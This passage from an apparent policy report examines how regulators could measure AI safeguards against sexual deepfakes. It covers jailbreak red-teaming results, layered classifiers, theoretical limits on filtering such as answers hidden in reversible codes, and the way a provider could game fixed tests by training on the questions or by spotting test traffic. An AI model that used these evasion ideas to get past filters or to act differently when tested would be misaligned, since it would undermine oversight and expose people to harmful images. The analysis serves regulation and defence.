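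The original tests had often relied on a fixed set of older attacks, which a defence's designers can prepare for. Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knew the defence and had plenty of computing power. Their figure therefore overstates how often an ordinary user would get past a commercial service with several layers of safeguards. The figure still gives an authority good reason to ask whether a provider's testers were free to change their methods after each failure.

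Public competitions give thousands of people that freedom. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the British institute ran one against 22 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about one in 30, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts, which one determined person can make in a day.

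The results also indicate that models will not become safe simply by becoming more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute compared the models' robustness in the competition with their scores on a difficult science exam. The exam scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the differences between safeguards to how much work and money companies put into them. This weakens any defence that a provider's model was not advanced enough to be safe.

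### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that such investment works. In early 2025 it introduced filters based on a "constitution", a set of written rules for what its model may help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company used these rules to generate artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content, then trained one filter for requests and another for answers on these examples. To cover a new threat, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

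Anthropic's filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company also offered rewards for defeating the filters, and participants found one universal jailbreak. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent, and the model refused an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters, because a filter that checks an answer without the request can fail to detect that the answer is harmful. Some of these attacks also made the model less useful. One cut its score on the science exam from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent. An attacker may therefore get past a safeguard and still receive poor advice, although the British institute's best jailbreaks had little effect on the model's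 usefulness.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that assesses requests and answers together. A probe first screens every conversation. It needs little computing power because it reads the internal activity that the model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier that needs more computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

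| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (first system = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
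| Probe, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000. Anthropic says the system requires about 1 per cent more computation.

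The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. Testers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference could be due to chance. Even if the final version were as weak as the third, a test of this size would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The testers may also have missed attacks that more skilled people could find. Experts from outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

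The fall in cost is much clearer, and it matters under Hand's formula. A provider could plausibly argue that a filter is too great a burden if it adds almost a quarter to computing costs, but that argument is very weak if it adds 1 per cent. However, a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that builds an app on someone else's hosted model can't install one itself.

### Safeguards on later models

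Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet against cyberattacks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarises the tests in the system card. Members of the public made about 100,000 attempts to bypass the safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, which worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none.

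Shortly after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have broken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The number of jailbreaks a company reports therefore depends partly on what it counts as one.

Much of the protection comes from blocking harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. It still reduced false alarms compared with Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its scale.

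OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a large improvement in refusal training. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, so fewer attacks should succeed against the complete service than against the model alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which helps to stop old weaknesses from returning.

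An authority cannot use these figures to rank the two companies. OpenAI reports refusals on tests it chose itself, while Anthropic mostly reports what testers found in a given number of attempts. Each company can show improvement over its own earlier models, but the ban compares a provider's safeguards with the state of the art across the industry.

### Image generators

*RISE* (2026), a study by the AI security company White Circle, found that automated attacks got OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 to produce nudity for a low single-digit percentage of prompts, and Google's Nano Banana 2 for a much higher percentage. GPT-Image-2 was the newest and strictest of the OpenAI image models in the study, so OpenAI's safeguards seem to have improved. But Nano Banana 2 is also recent, so newer models are not always safer.

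The researchers tried each prompt three times and counted it as successful if any resulting image crossed a threshold set by an automated judge. Human reviewers confirmed fewer violations on GPT-Image-2 than the judge had flagged, though they confirmed some in every experiment. Nudity also includes more than the ban covers, since a nude image of an invented adult is lawful. The study is therefore better evidence of how much providers differ than of how often they break the law.

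### Mathematical limits on filtering

Theorists have also asked whether a perfect safeguard is possible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove that no filter can decide correctly in every case whether a text has a forbidden meaning. One of their arguments treats the text as a possible computer program and applies a classic theorem that no general procedure can determine what every program will do. This argument assumes no limit on a program's length or running time, but real outputs are limited.

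Their other main argument is more practical. A capable model can follow instructions to rewrite its answer in a reversible code, so text that looks harmless could encode a harmful answer. A filter that checks only the text can't tell the difference, and it would have to block almost everything to be certain of blocking every harmful answer. Filters that also check the request, like Anthropic's newer ones, have more information, but they still can't catch every disguised answer.

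Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) study the model itself in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and training has reduced the bad part to a small share, α. Each sentence of a hostile prompt makes the model behave a little more like the bad part. In simplified form, the odds that the bad part controls the answer after n sentences are

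α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

where β measures how easily a sentence distinguishes the two parts. However small α is, the exponential eventually overtakes it. If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, the odds are even after about 28 sentences. If further training makes the bad part a million times smaller, an attacker needs only about twice as many sentences.

So training that only makes bad behaviour rarer cannot rule it out. But the proof assumes that some bad behaviour remains, that the two parts are distinguishable and that the prompt can be long enough. It also does not cover safeguards outside the model. A provider can limit prompt length, filter answers or close an account after repeated suspicious requests.

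Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can decode hostile prompts that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof hides the request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing time to solve. The model has enough time to solve it, but a filter that uses less computation does not. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the outputs is impractical. Both results rest on assumptions from cryptography about which problems are hard for computers.

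Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot guarantee safety. This conclusion does not apply to Anthropic's probe, which has that access, but the probe may still be insecure.

These worst-case results prove that a successful attack exists under certain assumptions, but they don't show how many people will find it or how long that will take. People reasonably expect a landlord to fit a good lock even though an expert can pick almost any household lock. To enforce a duty to use reasonable and adequate safeguards, an authority also has to know how much effort the attack takes and whether ordinary users can repeat it.

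A provider could cite the theorems to explain why its filter is imperfect, but not to excuse one that fails after 10 minutes. The theorems also strengthen the case for monitoring and rapid correction, because a provider that knows its filter must be incomplete should expect failures. They apply less neatly to images. A user could in theory obtain a disguised image and decode it with other software, but most people who use a nudifying app want to upload a photograph and press a button.

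### Open-weight models and filtered training data

Publishing a model's parameters removes most of these obstacles, because users can strip out the safeguards and the provider can't restore them. According to a summary of the talk by Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure may understate the difference, since a user who has removed the safeguards never has to defeat them again.

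Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can protect the public. According to the UK AI Security Institute, recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A strong safeguard on the best closed model therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare before open-weight models offer similar abilities without that safeguard.

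Offenders have avoided safeguards against sexual deepfakes for years by using open-weight image models. Safeguards on popular services are still useful, because many people who would use a phone app to make a fake nude of a classmate would not install and alter a model.

The most durable safeguard for an open-weight model is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of a set of small language models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

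Filtering probably works best against abilities that depend on specific facts, such as details about a particular virus, because a developer can leave those facts out. Sexual deepfakes are harder to prevent, since a model can combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of people and lawful nudes, as the experiments with children in glasses suggest. To prevent such combinations reliably, the provider of an open-weight image model might have to remove nearly all nudity or nearly all people from the training data, and removing people would make the model useless for most purposes.

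### Cost, breadth and lifetime

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. That has not changed since the first chatbots, but for the best-defended closed models, the effort needed to find a jailbreak, the number of forbidden requests it unlocks and how long it keeps working have all changed.

Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cyber safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended it for all users. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The technique therefore worked for at most three weeks after launch, and the model was offline for most of that time.

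The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Its 99 per cent success rate applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and a variation of that technique might get past the classifier more often.

The jailbreak was also narrow. Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but it reports that government testers who examined both the old and new safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

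After the incident, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method covers, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily people can find it. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the grade is 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had a tool to find it, but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

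This approach would work badly for sexual deepfakes. Nudifiers already exist, so a jailbreak of a popular image editor gives users little new ability and would score at or near 0. Yet each picture harms the person in it, even if another tool could have made it. An authority enforcing the ban would do better to ask whether the jailbreak works on any photograph and whether a teenager could follow it.

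How long a jailbreak keeps working matters most once it is public. An expert may need 30 hours to find a jailbreak that others can copy in a minute. For a hosted image editor, the number of victims then depends largely on how quickly the provider notices the jailbreak and blocks it.

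## What a numerical pass mark would measure

A number would be much easier to enforce than the words "reliably prevent". The European Commission's guidelines could, for example, treat safeguards as reliable if no more than one attempt in 1,000 produced a forbidden picture. Providers would know their target before launch, and an authority could check it without arguing about how good a filter is. China already sets pass marks of this kind for generative AI services. But a failure rate depends on which prompts the testers use and how they mark the results, and a large service could still fail many times even after a perfect score.

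### From a failure rate to a number of pictures

Let p be the probability that one attempt produces a forbidden output. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next, the probability of at least one forbidden output in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p)^n is the chance that the safeguards hold in all n attempts. With p at 0.1 per cent, the chance of a forbidden output passes 50 per cent after 693 attempts and reaches 63 per cent after 1,000. If the provider cut p to 0.01 per cent, reaching 50 per cent would take about 6,900 attempts. That many attempts would deter a person typing prompts by hand, but not someone running a script.

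For a whole service, at least one failure is practically certain, so the expected number of failures is more useful than the probability of at least one. This is n × p, the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose users of an image editor make ten million requests a year for pictures that the ban covers. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the editor produces 10,000 forbidden pictures. A small competitor that receives 10,000 such requests produces ten at the same rate. Both would get the same result under a pass mark written as a rate, although the larger service produces a thousand times as many forbidden pictures.

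An obligation of result would require no forbidden pictures at all. The larger editor would need a failure rate of about one in 195 million to have a 95 per cent chance of producing none in a year.

### What a clean test can rule out

A test without failures may mean that the safeguards are good or that the testers were unlucky. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often accept a 5 per cent risk of being misled, so they look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It is very close to

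p = 3/n

If a system passes every test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is about 0.1 per cent, and a system that fails exactly that often would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Forbidden pictures this would allow in ten million requests |
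|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

To demonstrate a rate of one in 195 million, testers would need nearly 600 million clean attempts.

A numerical test can show that safeguards are poor much more easily than it can show that they are good. If 30 of 3,000 attempts to get a harmful output succeed, the authority can be fairly sure that the safeguards fail between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of the time for that kind of prompt, and the provider can't dismiss the result as bad luck.

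### Why attackers break the formulas

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, but real attempts depend on one another. The first formula overstates the danger if a filter always blocks a certain prompt, because sending that prompt 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. It understates the danger if an attacker learns from each refusal.

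Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 always gets past an image editor's safeguards and the other 999 never do. A tester who picks phrasings at random will measure a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, which suggests 10,000 forbidden pictures in ten million requests. Then someone posts the working phrasing online, and users copy it into 1 per cent of those requests. The editor now produces 100,000 forbidden pictures from the copied prompts alone, although nobody has changed the system. This is why Nasr and colleagues could defeat defences whose designers had measured failure rates near zero.

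An authority would also have to define what counts as an attempt. White Circle, for example, gave each prompt three tries. If each picture has an independent 2 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the three is harmful is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. A laboratory that counts each picture separately could therefore honestly report 2 per cent for the same system that another, counting each set of three tries as one attempt, reports at 6 per cent.

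A pass mark could instead use hours of skilled work. For example, a provider might pass if a team of experts found no universal jailbreak in 30 hours. If discoveries come at a steady average rate, the rule of three applies here too, so 30 hours without a jailbreak cannot rule out an average of one every ten hours. The result would still depend on the team's skill, but it would measure the effort an attack takes.

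### China's pass marks

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, providers file their services with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003 and issued by China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, introduced numerical pass marks and covers the safety assessment that providers submit when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published the committee's work as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

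Both documents list 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that covers subversion of state power as well as obscenity and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include infringing copyright, using someone's likeness without permission and giving badly inaccurate medical information. Much of the list is political censorship, but the method would work for any list of forbidden outputs.

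The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Under the 2025 standard, the bank has to cover every language and type of output the service offers. The provider also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religious and other beliefs, gender and health. The 2025 standard's assessment appendix calls for the provider to update the banks at least monthly, and a separate list of at least 10,000 keywords at least weekly.

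| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

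The cap on wrongful refusals is the part most worth copying, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. A European test for sexual deepfakes could likewise cap the share of lawful requests that a provider's filter blocks.

The marks for harmful answers look lenient. If 10 per cent of ten million relevant requests produced a forbidden output, there would be a million such outputs. The marks look lenient partly because the 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before other software processes it. A service that adds a good output filter should do better, but this mark does not measure how much better.

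An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about using a person's likeness without permission, a model that fails all 20 could still score 99 per cent. Any test for the EU ban would need a separate mark for each kind of forbidden material.

The rules for the question banks set a minimum number of questions for each subject but no minimum for jailbreaks. The 2025 standard requires providers to monitor for hostile inputs but sets no pass mark for them. A good score therefore mainly shows how a model responds to straightforward requests.

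TC260-003 allows providers to carry out the assessment themselves or hire an outside body. If they do it themselves, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal review must sign the report, which makes them personally answerable for the figures. But the company still writes the test questions, runs the test and scores the results. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the national standard. Their involvement helps to make the tests practical, but they also benefit if the tests are easy.

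There is little public evidence on how well the scheme works. In a note on its translation of the national standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because companies in China compete fiercely and release new models rapidly. The pass marks have not kept up with the technology. Every one in the table was the same in February 2024 as in the standard issued 14 months later, although models improved greatly in between.

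### How a fixed test wears out

A fixed test becomes less informative as companies prepare for it. The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is sensible engineering, but the rules for building the banks don't prevent a provider from using the same questions for training and for the official assessment.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 300 of 2,000 test questions (15 per cent). The provider trains it on those 300, and it then fails 20 of the original 2,000 (1 per cent). On 2,000 new questions about the same subjects, it fails 240 (12 per cent). The official score has improved by 14 percentage points, but the model's real behaviour has improved by only three, because the model has mostly learned the answers to particular questions.

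Test questions can also leak. Copies of a published test can end up in the training data of later models, even if no company intends to cheat. When testers use a hosted model, their prompts pass through the provider's servers, where staff can read them in the logs. A provider that recognised a test could switch on stricter filters until it ended, much as some carmakers gamed emissions tests.

The score also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides which answers are harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, so the correct score is 90 per cent. A keyword list might flag 60 of them and 20 harmless answers, for a score of 92 per cent. A stricter classifier might flag 95 of them and 45 harmless answers, for a score of 86 per cent. If the pass mark lies between those two scores, the model passes when the keyword list grades its answers and fails when the classifier does.

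TC260 dealt with this by requiring 90 per cent under each of three graders: people, keywords and a classifier. A model that fails human review therefore cannot pass because of a lenient keyword list. The 2025 standard requires 90 per cent from people and from "technical means such as keywords and classification models", which seems to let a provider use only one kind of software. Graders of sexual images would face harder questions, such as whether the person shown is identifiable or looks under 18.

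The result also depends on luck. A model that gives harmful answers 11 per cent of the time should fail a test with a limit of 10 per cent, but if testers draw 1,000 questions from a very large pool, the model will pass about one time in six. A provider that could keep retaking the test with new questions would have a slightly better than even chance of passing within four tries.

### Fresh and secret questions

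Replacing enough of a test's questions shows whether a model has learned to avoid a kind of output or only to handle the old questions. The Chinese documents call for monthly updates but do not specify how many questions must be new, so a provider could arguably comply by replacing one.

A secret question bank written by the authority would be a stronger remedy, since providers could not train on questions they had never seen. Testers would have to use ordinary accounts and replace questions often, because each test reveals some questions to the provider.

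Keeping the questions secret is less fair to providers. A company could not check before launch whether it would pass, and it could not object to a badly written question without seeing it. Difficulty would also vary from test to test. If the autumn questions were harder than the spring ones, two companies with equally good filters could get different results, and only one might be fined.

An authority could reduce these problems with some extra work. It could run each new set of questions on the same few reference models and adjust the pass mark if they all did worse. It could publish old questions as practice material. After a failure, it could show the provider the prompts and pictures that counted against it, though the authority would then have to replace those prompts. New jailbreaks need a separate rule, because it would be harsh to fail a provider over a method that someone posted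 the night before. The authority might include only methods that had been public for at least, say, two weeks, which would also test how quickly the provider corrects known weaknesses.

Even then, the pass mark would work best as a minimum, since safeguards that fail a fair test of plain requests are hardly reliable. Skilled attackers would also need to run open-ended tests.

### When the test itself is a crime

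Testing for child sexual abuse material has an additional problem, because a successful attack produces an illegal picture. The UK Government's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes companies as "legally blocked" from such tests or at significant legal risk if they run them.

The need for large samples makes this worse. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 3,000 attempts will produce about 30 illegal pictures, which someone has to examine and keep secure. A pass mark of zero failures would limit the number of pictures, since testers could stop at the first failure. But they would then have only a rough idea of how often the model fails.

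#### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Section 111 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offers a possible solution. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The testers may investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. The second purpose suits ordinary image generators. The offences include extreme pornography and sexual deepfakes of adults as well as child abuse images.

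The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The possible testers named in the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. Ministers also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers who might find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

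This arrangement is designed for a technology that changes quickly. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but the Secretary of State can then authorise a new tester without another vote. The power has existed since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it by early December, so British testers still lack the defence. The Act also permits testing without requiring it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners argued more was needed when the government announced the plan.

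#### A British offence that needs no failure rate

Section 72 of the same Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the offence should cover a LoRA file trained for this purpose. It is unclear whether the EU ban covers such a file.

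A prosecutor has to prove what the tool was made or adapted for, not how often its safeguards fail. The offence therefore needs no pass mark, but it does not cover ordinary image generators with weak safeguards. The UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

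Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images. It applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone made or supplied the tool for that use. The operator of such a tool would therefore find it hard to rely on a disclaimer that a reasonable person would not believe.

#### Testing under the EU ban

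The EU ban's "without right" exception for testing depends on national law, so a company with safety teams in several member states may have to check each state's criminal law. A test that is lawful in one country could be a crime in another, and so could sending the resulting pictures to colleagues there.

Member states may soon have an opportunity to give testers a clear defence. In June 2026, INHOPE reports, the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, including new rules on AI systems designed or adapted to produce abuse material. Once the EU formally adopts the revision, national parliaments will have to amend their criminal laws, and they could add the defence then.

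#### Stand-in tests

Developers without permission have to test indirectly. They can check a request filter without passing the prompts on to the image model, so that no picture results, but this measures only one layer of safeguards. An organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images could also run a provider's detection software on them and report the error rate, without giving the provider any pictures.

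Another method is to test separately the abilities that a model would have to combine. If an image model cannot produce realistic nudity, it is unlikely to produce realistic sexual images of children. If it can draw both nude adults and ordinary children, the developer has reason to worry but does not know how often the model would combine them. The experiments with children in glasses went further by measuring a harmless combination of this kind.

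A failure rate from such an experiment cannot be used as the failure rate for abuse images. A provider's filters may block sexual requests about children far more reliably than requests for glasses, but offenders will also work much harder to get round them. If a stand-in test gives a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate for abuse images could be higher or lower, so an authority could not use the result to prove that a provider had met a 0.1 per cent limit. Stand-ins are more useful for comparisons. A developer can run the same experiment before and after changing the training data, and a large fall in the number of children in glasses is a good sign that the change helped.

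## Cryptographic standards: open competitions and retirement dates

Encryption standards face the same problem as tests of AI safeguards, because attackers keep finding new attacks while the old ones remain known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its predecessor have set encryption standards since the 1970s, and companies outside the US government follow them too. Before NIST approves an encryption method through one of its public competitions, experts try to break one another's proposals. NIST looks for methods that are stronger than known attacks require, and it announces dates after which federal agencies must stop using old ones. Those dates have often come many years after experts learned of a weakness.

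### From DES to AES

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who finds the key can read the message. In January 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher whose keys are 56 bits (ones and zeros) long. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 million billion. The same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. The government reviewed DES roughly every five years and kept renewing it.

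Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a DES key in June 1997, after about three months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

NIST had started looking for a successor in January 1997. It accepted 15 proposals, published them and invited attacks. Competitors had a strong motive to break rival designs, and cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry during the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

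AES keys have at least 128 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The Foundation's machine could have tried every DES key in about nine days, but it would need roughly 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. In 2011 researchers published a method faster than trying every key, but it reduces the work only about fourfold. Attacks on AES could therefore improve a great deal before they threatened anyone's data.

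NIST withdrew DES in May 2005, almost eight years after the volunteers found a key. Triple DES, a slower method that applies DES three times, remained approved for encryption until the end of 2023.

### SHA-1 and its two end dates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Software that signs a contract digitally usually signs the fingerprint, so a fraudster who can make two contracts with the same fingerprint can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. NIST published the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Finding a collision, two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ computations.

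In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in 2⁶⁹ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force requires. The attack was not yet practical, but in 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new digital signatures after 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first collision in February 2017, three years after the signature deadline.

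Other uses of SHA-1 continued, and in December 2022 NIST gave agencies until the end of 2030 to phase it out completely. That deadline falls almost 26 years after Wang's announcement. Browser makers moved faster and began rejecting certificates signed with SHA-1 in early 2017. A few companies control most browsers, so website owners had to replace their certificates or lose visitors.

### The post-quantum competition

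Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. Most websites do this with RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on different mathematical problems. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one powerful enough, but attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody does.

NIST asked for replacements in December 2016 and accepted 69 proposals a year later. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences on them between April 2018 and September 2025. Some proposals were under review for years before anyone broke them. In February 2022 a researcher showed how to break Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE in about an hour, just after NIST had kept it for further study. Neither had become a standard, so hardly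 anyone had to replace them.

In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The final version of Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), published on 27 October 2026, set a timetable for retiring the older methods. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning agencies may still use them at their own risk. It will disallow them after 2035. A 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes. In the discussion under Moody's *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), a member of the public said it seemed odd to approve a method fully until just before banning it. The final version deprecates every approved key size,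 according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

Important federal systems have less time. An executive order from June 2026 requires them to switch to post-quantum cryptography for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

| Method | First serious public warning | First practical break in public | NIST's end date | Years from warning to end date | Years from break to end date |
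|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DES | 1977 | June 1997 | May 2005 | 28 | 8 |
| SHA-1, new signatures | February 2005 | February 2017 | End of 2013 | 9 | 3 years before the break |
| SHA-1, all uses | February 2005 | February 2017 | End of 2030 | 26 | 14 |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994 | None published | End of 2035 | 41 | None |

Not all of the long delays were careless. When a warning concerns a quantum computer that nobody can yet build, there is time to find a good replacement, and a hasty one can be weak, as Rainbow and SIKE would have been. The delay in replacing DES is harder to excuse, because the remedy was only a longer key and the government had known about the objection since 1977.

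### How procurement law enforces the standards

NIST does not regulate private companies. Its standards get much of their force from procurement, since US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules, the chips or software that do the encrypting. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner then review the results and issue a certificate.

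NIST can therefore raise the legal requirement without a new law from Congress. Once NIST disallows a method, suppliers that want government customers have to remove it from their modules. After 2030, for instance, agencies will not be able to buy modules that still use SHA-1. Many private customers use the same products, so they get the change too.

However, a certificate covers a particular version of a module. If the supplier repairs a flaw, the new version may need another review, and in recent years suppliers have often waited more than a year for one. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version without a certificate.

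OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use. Its validated module included a random-number generator that NIST had approved without a competition. Many cryptographers suspected that the generator contained a back door for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. In 2013, researchers discovered that a bug stopped OpenSSL's version from working at all, even though it had passed validation. The developers left the bug in place, partly because fixing it would have meant paying for another validation.

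An authority that certified each version of an AI filter would have this problem within weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a new classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon had found. Cryptographic modules often wait much longer than that for review. It would be better to approve the provider's procedure for testing and releasing updates, and to let the provider install urgent repairs before the authority has checked them.

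### The findings of late 2026

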